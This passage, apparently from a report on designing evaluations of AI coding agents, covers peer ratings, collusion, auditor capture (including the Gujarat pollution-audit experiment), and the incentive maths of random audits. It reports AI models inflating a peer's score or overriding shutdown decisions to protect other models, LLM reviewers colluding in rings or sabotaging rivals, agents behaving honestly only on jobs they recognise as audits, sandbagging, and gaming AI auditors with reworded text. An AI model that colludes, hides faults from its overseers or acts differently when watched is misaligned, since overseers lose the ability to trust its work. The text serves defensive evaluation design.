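These scenarios are artificial. A real code reviewer doesn't usually have a file about its history of trust games with the author, or a document explaining that the author will be shut down if it scores 79. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind researchers looked at earlier experiments where models schemed to avoid shutdown, and found that the scheming came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. Without that language, the scheming dropped to almost nothing, and real business prompts almost never contain such language.

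Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of the task or goal. That answers the specific objection, but the standard prompt told the model to keep working until it had nothing left to do and that it needed no permission. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, calls this wording "agency-eliciting" and includes runs without it. Other runs used real company names, used peers from other model families, or replaced the trust games with a history of chats about the weather and travel. These are sensible checks, but the follow-up's supplement does not give score-inflation rates for them. The runs inside real coding tools involved only moving and deleting files, so they provide no evidence about ratings.

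A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and found effects in the same direction as the original study in most scenarios, but their sizes matched less consistently. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the published values, while Gemini 3 Flash was off by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it repeated its own Gemini 3 Flash runs with nothing changed. The replicators suspect that Google had altered the model without changing its name. If so, an evaluator who has tested a hosted model for favouritism needs to repeat the test periodically.

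The replication also gives a rough upper limit on score inflation for one small model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. After its final stage of training, its rates for all four protective behaviours, averaged over the three kinds of peer, added up to 15.1 points. Two behaviours other than score inflation made up 7.8 of those points, so inflated grades made up at most 7.3. Larger models could behave quite differently, though among five sizes of Qwen3.5 the larger ones generally protected peers less.

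Its most useful finding for an evaluator is that, across four models, protection did not differ significantly between an AI peer and a human employee who would be fired after a low score. That makes loyalty to other AIs a less likely explanation, although the experiment doesn't identify the actual cause. The original team doesn't claim to know the cause either. *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), from Berkeley RDI, the institute behind the original research, calls peer-preservation a descriptive label that implies no consciousness or genuine intent.

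An evaluator can reduce the effect without knowing its cause. The measured effect is the difference between ratings with and without a shutdown rule, so hiding a rating's consequences from the rater should remove most of it. A peer can check the dates in the billing patch without being told that the developer will retire the agent if the score is low. Hiding the consequences won't always work, because a capable model may still guess that its rating has some.

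Models also differ in how they respond to shutdown decisions. In a separate experiment with four models, *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Yang) found three profiles: strategic override, refusal on principle and full compliance. Models may also favour their own family. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more apparent concern for the welfare of models in their own family than for that of other models. Concern for welfare isn't the same as inflating a rating, but this finding is a reason for inflation tests to vary the peer's family.

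### Peers with nothing at stake

AI agents can rate one another quite well when the ratings have no consequences for anyone. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 35 questions each, answer all 420, and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. Excluding self-ratings, this gives 12 × 420 × 11 = 55,440 ratings. They repeated the scoring under three conditions: answers in random order with the models' names hidden, random order with names visible, and fixed order with names hidden.

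The same procedure was run on two existing sets of questions with known answers to check whether more accurate models received higher ratings. A model's average peer rating correlated with its accuracy at 0.904 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and at 0.873 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Self-ratings on TruthfulQA correlated with accuracy at 0.538. Squaring the TruthfulQA correlations shows that peer ratings accounted for about 82% of the variation in accuracy between models, and self-ratings for about 29%.

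These correlations are between averages over 264 questions in one case and 611 in the other, with 11 raters per answer. They show that peers can rank models well when there are many questions and raters, but they provide little evidence about how reliable a single rating of a single patch is. The models may also have seen these well-known questions before, whereas in the billing example the peer would have to think of 2028 without the help of a published answer.

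The ratings also changed for reasons unrelated to quality. Showing the models' names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. When the answers were in a fixed order, the model whose answer came first scored 0.39 points higher than it did in random order. Because the same model was always first, this isn't a clean measure of the effect of position. The rise is about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with the peer rating's weight of 0.1 it would add 0.004 to the combined score. Shuffling the answers is an easy way to remove this small effect.

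Judges also differed markedly in severity. This mostly cancels out if every judge rates every agent, but if each patch gets only three raters, its score depends partly on whether it happens to get generous ones. To correct for this, the evaluator can have all raters score some of the same patches, then subtract each rater's usual deviation from the group. No rater should have a stake in these shared patches, because otherwise it could change its own correction by rating them strategically.

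### Shared blind spots

The judges in *Agents-as-Peers* agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.609 between pairs. Margalit and colleagues warn against treating agreement as proof of accuracy, since judges may share preferences, training data or errors. But agreement doesn't prove that judges overlook the same problems, because two competent judges will agree whenever both are right.

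An evaluator can plant known faults to test whether raters make the same mistakes. Suppose two raters each review 100 faulty patches and each miss 30 of the faults. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss about 9 faults. If they both miss the same 27, the second rater adds almost nothing, because it catches only 3 of the faults the first one missed. Some faults are harder to see than others, so more overlap than independence predicts is normal, and the evaluator should compare the overlap between different pairs of raters on the same faults.

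Shared errors also weaken the usual remedy of asking several peers and taking the median, the middle rating. If each of three raters misses a fault 30% of the time, independently, at least two miss it with probability

$$3(0.3)^2(0.7) + (0.3)^3 = 0.216$$

so the median is wrong less often than one rater would be. With three copies of a model that always miss the same faults, the figure stays at 30%. And if each rater misses a subtle fault 70% of the time, a median of three independent raters is wrong 78% of the time, worse than a single rater. Leap years might well be that sort of fault.

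A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and could make it worse. A peer built on the same model as the coding agent may therefore both miss the leap-year fault and like the way the patch is written. Hiding the agent's name doesn't help much, because the fault and the style are both in the patch.

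### Drawing raters at random

Against collusion, random choice works well. Suppose there are 30 eligible raters, five of them allies of the agent whose patch is under review. The evaluator draws three at random and takes the median. The allies control the result if they get at least two of the three seats. There are 4,060 possible draws, of which

$$\binom{5}{2}\times 25 + \binom{5}{3} = 250 + 10 = 260$$

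have two or three allies. That is about 6.4%. In another 36.9% of draws there is exactly one ally, which can't set the result alone but can push the median up to the higher of the two honest ratings. With an ordinary average, one ally's extreme rating counts in full, so the ring can move the result by a lot in 43.3% of draws.

| Allies among 30 raters | One rater | Median of three | Median of five |
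|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 25.1% | 19.1% |
| 15 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The figures are the chance that allies control the result. A larger panel reduces that chance only when allies are a minority of the pool, and reduces it most when they are a small minority. A larger pool reduces it more. If the same five allies are among 300 raters, they control the median of a three-rater panel in less than 0.07% of draws, because at least two of them must be on the panel.

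But a developer can easily create more agents. If the ring's developer registers another 25 copies, it has 30 of 55 raters and controls the median 57% of the time. The evaluator should therefore draw companies first and then one agent from each, treating companies with common owners as one. It should also keep the first panel drawn, because an agent that can withdraw its patch and resubmit it for a new panel has a 48% chance that its allies will control the median at least once in ten tries.

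If the agent picks its own raters, it picks three allies, and the 6.4% chance of a panel made up entirely of allies becomes 100%. If all the raters run on one model, drawing them at random makes no difference, because every panel has the same blind spots.

### When raters choose what to rate

Between random assignment and free choice there are systems where raters state a preference. Academic conferences work like this: reviewers bid on the papers they want, and the organisers take the bids into account. In simulated conferences, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, studied how often an author's allies get to review the author's paper. If there are $A-1$ other reviewers, of whom $m$ are allies, and the paper gets $R$ of them at random, the chance of at least one ally is

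$$P = 1 - \binom{A-1-m}{R}\Big/\binom{A-1}{R}$$

The chance that the panel includes at least one ally lies between $1-e^{-E}$ and $E$, where $E = Rm/(A-1)$ is the expected number of allies on the panel. For the 30 raters above, $E$ is 3 × 5 / 30 = 0.5, so the bounds are 39.3% and 50%, and the exact chance is 43.3%.

With 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 and four reviewers per paper, a ring member's paper has only a 0.77% chance of getting an ally as a reviewer. Even then, the ally's top score can change the decision only if the paper is near the cutoff. The ring therefore got only 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion.

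Bidding removes this protection. If each of $m$ allies' bids succeeds with probability $\pi$, the chance of getting at least one ally is at least $1-(1-\pi)^m$, whatever the size of the pool. A member of a 20-member ring has 19 allies, so even a 10% success rate gives a chance of at least $1-0.9^{19}$, or 86%. The ring won 42.7% of its papers through collusion at that rate, and 71.0% at a 30% success rate. To keep the chance of an ally below 10%, the organisers could grant no more than 0.55% of such bids, which is almost the same as having no bidding.

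Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CABAL*, simulated the process in more detail, with language models playing 140 reviewers of 100 invented papers. They ran each conference with honest reviewers and again with colluding ones, keeping the papers, expertise and assignment procedure the same. Colluders targeted only those of their allies' papers that they were qualified to review. Collusion more than doubled the share of target papers they got to review, and they scored those papers about two points out of ten higher than honest reviewers did.

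The assignment rule helps explain this, because it ranked reviewers by expertise plus twice their bid. Raising a normal bid by one step added 2 to a reviewer's score, while expertise, measured by similarity between texts, could add at most 1. An evaluator who lets agents volunteer for jobs should check whether their bids can outweigh their expertise in this way.

If one of three raters colludes and adds two points, the average rises by 0.67. Effects on the whole conference were modest, which is reassuring if the goal is average quality but not if it is choosing one agent. Zhou and colleagues also tested methods for detecting collusion from bids, which found limited evidence of it. Colluders and honest specialists bid on many of the same papers. Looking only at the strongest bids gave precise results but found few of the colluders. Assigning qualified raters at random is safer than letting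 them choose what to rate and looking for collusion rings afterwards.

### When raters compete with the agents they rate

A peer can also gain by rating others too low. In a scheme like *Agents-as-Peers*, each agent's score is the average of the ratings it gets from the other 11. An agent that takes one point off every rating it gives lowers each rival's average by 1/11 of a point, or about 0.09, without changing its own. The agent gains from this only if the ranking matters, and then every agent has the same incentive to be harsh.

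Li and colleagues call this sabotage and compare it with collusion. Each 1% of reviews that were collusive changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers, compared with 0.7% for each 1% that were sabotage. But sabotage reduced the correlation between scores and quality by 0.20, while collusion barely affected it. Simulated reviewers sabotaged 61% of the time when an agent's average past score determined how many papers it could submit, up from 10% under a fixed limit. An evaluator who gives better-rated agents more work creates the same incentive to sabotage.

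Rings make sabotage more attractive because a place taken from an outsider may go to any member. If a member of a five-agent ring cares about the ring's total, it gains five times as much from successful sabotage as it would alone, at the same risk of getting caught.

Language models sabotaged more than this incentive explains. Li and colleagues had 50 agents review each other's papers, with two rings of five. Under the fixed limit, ring members running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 75% of their opportunities to sabotage outsiders, while reviewers who weren't in a ring took 12% of theirs. For Qwen3.7-Flash the rates were 30% and 13%. When ring members were told to count only their own papers, 44% of the gap between them and the other reviewers remained for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen. Simulated agents that followed the payoffs exactly showed no such gap. The prompts assigned agents to rings and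 offered sabotage as an explicit option, so the rates don't predict how often ordinary reviewers would think of it. But the results suggest that putting agents on teams can bias their ratings even when the team has nothing to gain.

The evaluator can split the agents into two groups, have each group rate only the other, and rank agents only within their own group. No agent can then directly improve its position by marking down the ones it rates. This produces two rankings, which the evaluator can't merge without outside evidence on how the groups compare. Colluding agents in different groups can also still trade favours.

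### Paying raters for agreement

A more ambitious approach from economics, called peer prediction, rewards raters for honest effort when nobody can check the right answer. It does this by comparing each rating with another rater's. The simplest version rewards raters when their ratings match, but then everyone can get the reward by giving five stars. A better version takes how often two raters match on the same job and subtracts how often they match on different jobs. Raters who give everything five stars match equally often in both cases, so they get no reward.

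Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, describe why this can still fail. In their example, raters judge essays as good or bad, and can check the quality, the writing or just the length. Checking quality takes effort and gives the right verdict 70% of the time. Checking the writing is right about the writing 90% of the time, and length is obvious. Half of all essays are good on each count, and length has nothing to do with quality. Two raters who both check quality agree on an essay with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The same calculation for the others gives:

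| What both raters check | Match on the same essay | Match on different essays | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Writing | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Raters are paid six times as much for checking an essay's length as for reading it properly. A conscientious rater can't fix this alone, because if she judges quality while the others judge length, her verdicts match theirs only half the time and she is paid nothing. Kong and Schoenebeck credit the general criticism to Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, who pointed out that raters often agree more on signals that take little effort to check than on those that take more. For patches, the easily checked signal might be tidy code or a long explanation.

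AI raters can do this without planning to, because copies of one model tend to notice the same superficial things. Training them on such payments would reward whatever they already agree on, including shared mistakes.

Kong and Schoenebeck's remedy assumes that careful raters can predict what careless ones would say, as someone who has read an essay properly can predict the verdict of a person who only glanced at the grammar. Their method asks raters for both judgments and pays more for agreement on the careful one beyond what the low-effort ones explain. But the evaluator must either know which signals take little effort or have many jobs to learn this from. A group of colluding raters could also agree on something arbitrary that no list of low-effort signals would include, such as a high rating whenever the patch has an even number of lines. Pairing raters at random limits this, because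 a member of a five-agent group among 30 raters is paired with another member only 4 times in 29, or about 14% of the time.

### Asking for a failing case

For code, the evaluator can often avoid relying on opinions it can't verify by asking each peer for an input that makes the patch give the wrong result. A peer checking for leap-year errors would submit 31 January 2028, and the evaluator would run the patch on that date.

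With this method, one valid objection is enough. If each of three independent raters has a 30% chance of finding the fault, at least two find it 22% of the time, but at least one finds it 66% of the time. Allies can hide the fault only if they fill all three seats, which happens in 10 of the 4,060 possible draws, or 0.25%. Sabotage is also harder, because an invented fault won't appear when the evaluator runs the program. If the raters are copies of one model and always find or miss the same faults, the chance stays at 30%, so the raters still need to differ.

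The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a wrong result. A rival could submit a date in the year 12,000, which makes the program fail even though no customer will ever be billed then. Whether the correct date is in February or is 1 March depends on the company that asked for the fix. No input can show that the new rule is hard to read or maintain, so the evaluator still has to rely on the peers' opinions for those qualities.

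## Checking the auditors

An auditor can judge whether the new date rule is easy to maintain, and she has time to run the billing program on dates she chooses, so she is the most likely to find the leap-year fault. But her report can be wrong for two reasons, which need different remedies.

An auditor is gamed when she is honest but sees misleading evidence. The developer might show her only its ten best patches, or the coding agent might recognise that a job is an audit and take more care than usual. An auditor is captured when she has a reason to misreport what she finds or to avoid finding it, usually because the developer chose her, pays her or may hire her later. Even without a bribe, an auditor who hopes for next year's contract may stop looking after the first hour.

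Random sampling makes an auditor much harder to game. Suppose 20 of a developer's 100 patches are faulty. If the developer picks ten for the audit, it can choose only sound ones. If the evaluator draws ten at random, at least one will be faulty about 90% of the time. Random sampling doesn't help with a captured auditor, who can find a faulty patch and leave it out of her report.

To tell which problem it has, the evaluator can give the same evidence to a second auditor with no ties to the developer. If the second auditor is much harsher, the first was either captured or less able. The evaluator can also give the first auditor a random sample instead of the developer's selection. If her verdict gets worse, the selection was misleading her.

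### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on captured auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered all 473 eligible plants in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat.

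Under the old system's rules, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the type that made up most of the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably skipping some of the readings.

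In 2009, the researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. The new arrangement made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
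- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The measure of accuracy compared each auditor's readings with the repeat readings. If $\delta_p$ is the auditor's reading for pollutant $p$ minus the repeat reading, divided by the standard deviation of the repeat readings, then the auditor's score was

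$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{6}\sum_{p \in \text{water}}\delta_p + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{p \in \text{air}}\delta_p\right)$$

with zero meaning agreement. Errors can cancel in this formula, since an auditor who reads one pollutant too low and another too high may still come out at zero. An evaluator who copies the scheme should average the sizes of the errors instead.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of the plants under the old arrangement. The auditors had reported airborne particles within the legal limit at 93% of those plants, including 73% with levels between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported about 84% of readings as within the limit, while the colleges found 56%.

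Under the new arrangement, that gap of 28.8 percentage points was 23.4 points (81%) smaller. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, auditors under this arrangement still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and these firms were 18 points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new arrangement than under the old one. So better firms joining the scheme can't explain the change. These firms had reported falsely even though the formal rules already applied to them.

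About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme. J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and her co-authors belong, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The average effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, which fits how the regulator behaved. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the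 limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

### What the experiment can and cannot attribute

The experiment shows that the four changes together made reporting more accurate and reduced pollution, but not how much each contributed, because every plant in the new scheme got all four. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Higher pay without repeat readings gives an auditor more money for the same false report, and repeat readings do little if plants can still choose auditors known to be lenient.

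There is weaker evidence about two of the parts. When accuracy pay began in the second year, auditors in the new scheme reported pollution levels 0.26 standard deviations higher, interrupting a downward trend. This suggests the bonus helped, if nothing else changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old arrangement after they learned that someone had checked their work there. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or the central pool.

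All the changes were aimed at capture. Plants in both groups still knew in advance when the auditor would come, so they could run their filters harder that day and mislead even an honest auditor. Cleaner running on audit days would also make the auditors' readings lower than the colleges' unannounced ones, but it can't account for most of that gap, because dates were announced under the new arrangement too, where the gap was only about 5 points. Duflo and colleagues expect that, if anything, plants with stricter auditors had more reason to clean up for the visit.

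Checking more often was less effective. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), describes a second experiment that doubled government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. The report's explanation is that several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. An evaluator who doubles the number of audits but does nothing with the findings may likewise see little improvement.

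Gujarat's regulator adopted the main reforms in January 2015, according to the research funder 3ie. J-PAL adds that software now assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. Plants still pay the auditors, but at a fixed price. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could shrink if the people who repeat the readings start colluding with the auditors.

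An evaluator could copy most of this for the billing program. It would draw an auditor at random for each job and pay her from a fund that all developers contribute to. For one audit in five, a second auditor would repeat the work without seeing the first report. Accuracy pay is harder to copy, because two auditors may disagree about whether a rule is easy to maintain, even though they could both measure the same chimney. The bonus should therefore depend only on findings that somebody can check by running the program.

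### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

AI companies mostly deal with their evaluators as Gujarat's plants once dealt with their auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for auditing the safety and security claims of leading AI companies. It reports that evaluators currently rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from those companies. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate each contract separately, and they have considerable say over the timing, scope and publication of the results. Several contributors work at organisations that carry out such evaluations and would gain work if audits became routine, though the proposal would also restrict how those organisations earn money.

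An evaluator that refuses payment can still be captured, because it needs access to the next model and the developer controls that access. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may put implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that would endanger their access.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which several evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has published a standard called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, payment under the standard should not depend on an audit's results, and evaluators should choose their own methods. Evaluators must also disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. These are sensible minimum rules, but an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on her findings can still lose the next contract by reporting too many problems, and disclosing that incentive doesn't remove it.

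Brundage and colleagues want stricter separation between auditors and the companies they audit. They say auditors should not sell consulting to those companies, and people should have to wait before moving from one to the other. They also say no auditor should depend on one client for a material share of its revenue. Other industries often limit that share to 10% or 15%, which is difficult to meet when there are so few leading AI companies. A firm with equal-sized clients needs at least seven of them to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. They suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could take on other clients.

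Many of the people who know enough to audit a leading AI company own shares in one, and excluding them all might leave too few auditors. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor may not directly own shares in the company she audits, but others on the team may if they disclose it. A person with a large stake could therefore still do much of the technical work. Many of the companies are private, so former employees can't easily sell their shares at short notice. Somebody who owns an index fund may also hold a small stake without choosing to, and Brundage and colleagues leave the exact rules for such cases to later work.

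For the billing job, the evaluator could ask every auditor whether she owns shares in the developer, its rivals or the company whose model the developer uses. An auditor who owns shares in a rival can gain by judging the developer too harshly.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way to pay auditors. They say evidence on the alternatives is limited, and they want progress towards one of them by the end of 2026. The options they list include payment by insurers, business customers or a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. But insurers have less reason to care about harm their policies don't cover.

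Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. As with Gujarat's central pool, no single company would pay its own assessor. But the pool was only one of four changes in Gujarat, and someone would still have to choose the assessors. If the companies chose them together, an assessor might avoid findings that embarrass the whole industry. Random assignment from a list of qualified assessors would prevent that if the companies didn't control the list.

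Legal requirements alone don't guarantee rigorous audits. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to undergo independent external evaluation if they can find qualified assessors. Companies are also expected to give those assessors appropriate access, but the Code doesn't specify what that includes. Because companies have to find their own assessors, they can look for lenient ones. Signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

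They also propose a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. Among other methods, it would have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. It could also revoke an auditor's accreditation, so an auditor would risk losing more than one fee.

### Random audits and the size of the penalty

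An evaluator that can't afford to audit every job can audit a random few and penalise any inflation it finds. How large the penalty must be depends on the chance of getting caught. Let $a$ be the share of jobs the evaluator audits and $c$ the share of inflated jobs that an audit catches. A developer gains $G$ by inflating the score of a job. If it is caught, it loses that gain and pays a penalty $F$. Inflation stops being worthwhile when

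$$ac\,F > (1-ac)\,G \quad\text{or}\quad F > G\,\frac{1-ac}{ac}$$

If the evaluator audits 5% of jobs and catches 80% of the inflated ones it audits, the chance of catching any given inflated job is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. If inflating a job gains the developer 1, the penalty must exceed 0.96 / 0.04 = 24 to deter this. A developer who inflates every job gets away with 24 of them, on average, before the evaluator catches one, so the penalty has to outweigh the gain from those 24.

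In the date example, if an audit catches the fault, the developer loses the 0.10 that an unaudited patch gets by default. This happens 4% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.004. Polishing the explanation gains 0.03, so the audit hardly deters it. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed 24 × 0.03 = 0.72, almost the flawed patch's entire score of 0.78. For a gain of 0.10, the penalty would have to exceed 2.4, which is more than the developer can lose on a single job. The evaluator would need to take points from other jobs, hold a deposit or exclude the developer for a time.

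Raising the audit rate lowers the required penalty quickly at first. With the catch rate unchanged, auditing 10% of jobs reduces the penalty from 24 to 11.5, and auditing 20% reduces it to 5.25. Raising the catch rate by the same factor has the same effect, because the penalty depends only on the product $ac$.

Very large penalties can hurt honest developers when auditors make mistakes. Suppose auditors wrongly accuse 2% of the honest jobs they examine. If they audit 50 of an honest developer's 1,000 jobs, the developer can expect one false accusation, and a penalty of 24 would cancel the reward for a lot of good work. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft report, take unresolved disputes to arbitration, and have its objections recorded. The developer should be able to contest a finding but not negotiate the wording of the conclusion.

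A large penalty also gives the developer more reason to bribe the auditor. A developer facing a penalty of 24 and the loss of its gain of 1 would pay up to 25 to make the finding disappear. If a second auditor repeats one audit in five and always exposes a buried finding, the first auditor must stand to lose more than four times the bribe to be deterred. For a bribe of 25, that is more than 100, so forfeiting one fee is unlikely to be enough. If half of all auditors bury what they find, the chance of punishing an inflated job falls from 4% to 2%, and the penalty needed to deter the developer rises from 24 to 49.

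An audit can also find inflation that nobody intended, and the evaluator can then correct the score without imposing a penalty.

### Audits that the agent recognises

All of these figures depend on the agent being unable to tell an audited job from an ordinary one. If it can always tell, it does the audited jobs honestly and inflates the rest. No penalty is large enough to deter it, because it never gets caught.

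Partial recognition also weakens deterrence. Suppose the agent recognises a share $h$ of audits, mistakes a share $f$ of ordinary jobs for audits, and inflates only the jobs it doesn't suspect. For a gain of 1, the penalty must exceed

$$\frac{a(1-h)+(1-a)(1-f)}{a\,c\,(1-h)} - 1$$

With the same 5% audit rate and 80% catch rate, and with one ordinary job in ten mistaken for an audit, this gives:

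| Share of audits recognised | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% (no better than guessing) | 24 |
| 50% | 43 |
| 80% | 107 |
| 95% | 428 |
| 100% | No penalty is enough |

An agent that recognises four audits in five therefore needs a penalty more than four times as large. The agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident went to great lengths to understand how a scorer worked, so it is prudent to expect capable agents to look for signs of a test. Those signs might include an invented company, an unusually tidy folder of code or a bug described too neatly.

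The evaluator can make ordinary jobs and audits look more alike. If the agent still recognises 80% of audits but also suspects half of all ordinary jobs, the required penalty falls from 107 to about 60. The agent also works honestly on every job it suspects, which is more than half of all jobs.

Where possible, it is better to choose the jobs for audit after the agent has finished them. The evaluator collects the month's real patches and then draws 5% for audit. The agent cannot tell which patches will be audited while it is writing them, because nobody has chosen them yet. The evaluator should fix the list of jobs before the draw and keep the first draw, so that neither side can influence the selection. The agent should not be able to edit its finished patches or logs before the audit.

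This works for faults that remain in the finished work, such as the leap-year rule. It works less well for rare and dangerous behaviour. An evaluator can't responsibly wait for a real case to find out whether the agent would misuse the billing company's bank details, so they have to build a test, which the agent may recognise.

If the agent handles leap years during an announced audit, it is able to handle them, but the audit doesn't show that it takes the same care on other days. Poor results are also ambiguous, because a model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, to stay below a safety threshold.

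The evaluator can compare announced audits with audits of randomly drawn finished jobs of similar difficulty. Suppose 90 of 100 announced jobs are right and 70 of 100 randomly drawn jobs are. The gap is 20 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 31. The agent may have recognised the audits, or the developer may have given those jobs more computing time. Either way, the announced result overstates how well the agent does ordinary work.

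The developer can also prepare for an audit even if the agent doesn't recognise the test. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They suggest putting distinctive marker text in the tests to help show later whether a model was trained on them. Auditors should also confirm that the system they test is the one customers get. The billing company gains little from an audit of a careful version of the agent if the developer sells it a faster, less careful one. A developer can also change the agent a week after the audit, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to name the version and settings it applies to, and to lapse when either changes materially.

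### AI auditors

Checking with a language model takes far less time and money than hiring an expert, so an AI auditor could examine every patch where a human examines one in twenty. Language models already often do the scoring in automated evaluations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

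Checking every job can make up for missing many faults. If an AI auditor checks every job and catches only 30% of inflated ones, the penalty needs to exceed only 2.3, compared with 24 for the human audits. But the AI auditor also makes more false accusations. If it wrongly flags 2% of honest jobs, a developer with 1,000 honest jobs gets 20 false flags instead of one. It is therefore better to have a human audit each flagged job and to penalise only what the human confirms.

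Suppose the human examines every flagged job and a random 5% of the others, and still catches 80% of the inflated ones. The chance of catching an inflated job is then

$$0.30\times0.8 + 0.70\times0.05\times0.8 = 0.268$$

so the penalty must exceed about 2.7. For 1,000 honest jobs, the human would do about 69 audits instead of 50. This is a large improvement for a modest amount of extra work, as long as the 30% holds.

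An AI auditor's verdict may be unreliable, because an agent can game the auditor with text, as it can any other judge model. The auditor should therefore run the program itself before it reads the agent's explanation, if it reads the explanation at all.

If the AI auditor is a model that anyone can use, a developer can also privately test as many versions of a patch as it likes before submitting one, which it couldn't do with a human auditor. Suppose each rewording of a faulty patch's comments has an independent 20% chance of getting past the auditor. The chance that at least one of ten rewordings succeeds is then $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Keeping the auditor's instructions private and changing the model from time to time make this testing less useful.

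If the auditor runs on the same model as the coding agent, it may miss the leap year for the same reason the agent did. For any fault the AI auditor never flags, the 30% becomes zero, only the human's random 5% is left, and the required penalty goes back up to 24. So the evaluator must not save money by having humans look only at jobs the AI auditor flagged.

AI auditors can also be captured, in a sense, because whoever picks the model, writes its instructions or decides which of several runs to report can steer the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse company information that is too sensitive to show an auditor directly. This could give auditors evidence they would otherwise never get, but if the company supplies the model and its instructions, the auditor is relying on the company's own account of its records. The auditor should choose the model, fix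 the instructions in advance and report every run. With the company's agreement, she should also plant a few problems in the records, without letting the model's operators know which ones, and check that the summary mentions them.

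## Choosing weights by resistance to manipulation

Inflation tests give the evaluator a rough estimate of how far each signal can rise without the work improving, and how much effort that takes. To turn those estimates into weights, the evaluator needs a model of how much inflation a given weight will cause.

### The basic result

A common model in economics makes each further step of inflation harder than the last. Inflating signal $j$ by an amount $d$ costs the agent

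$$\frac{d^2}{2\delta_j}$$

in effort, on the same scale as the combined score. A large $\delta_j$ means that the signal is easy to inflate, so its resistance to manipulation is $1/\delta_j$. Doubling the inflation takes four times the effort. That fits a task like polishing an explanation, where the first edit removes an obvious weakness and the tenth hardly helps.

If the signal has weight $w_j$, inflating it by $d$ adds $w_jd$ to the combined score, so the agent's net gain is

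$$w_jd - \frac{d^2}{2\delta_j}$$

The gain is largest when one more small step would add as much to the effort as to the score. The extra score per step is $w_j$ and the extra effort is $d/\delta_j$, so the agent stops at $d = w_j\delta_j$. Over all signals, the combined score rises by

$$\sum_j w_jd_j = \sum_j w_j^2\delta_j$$

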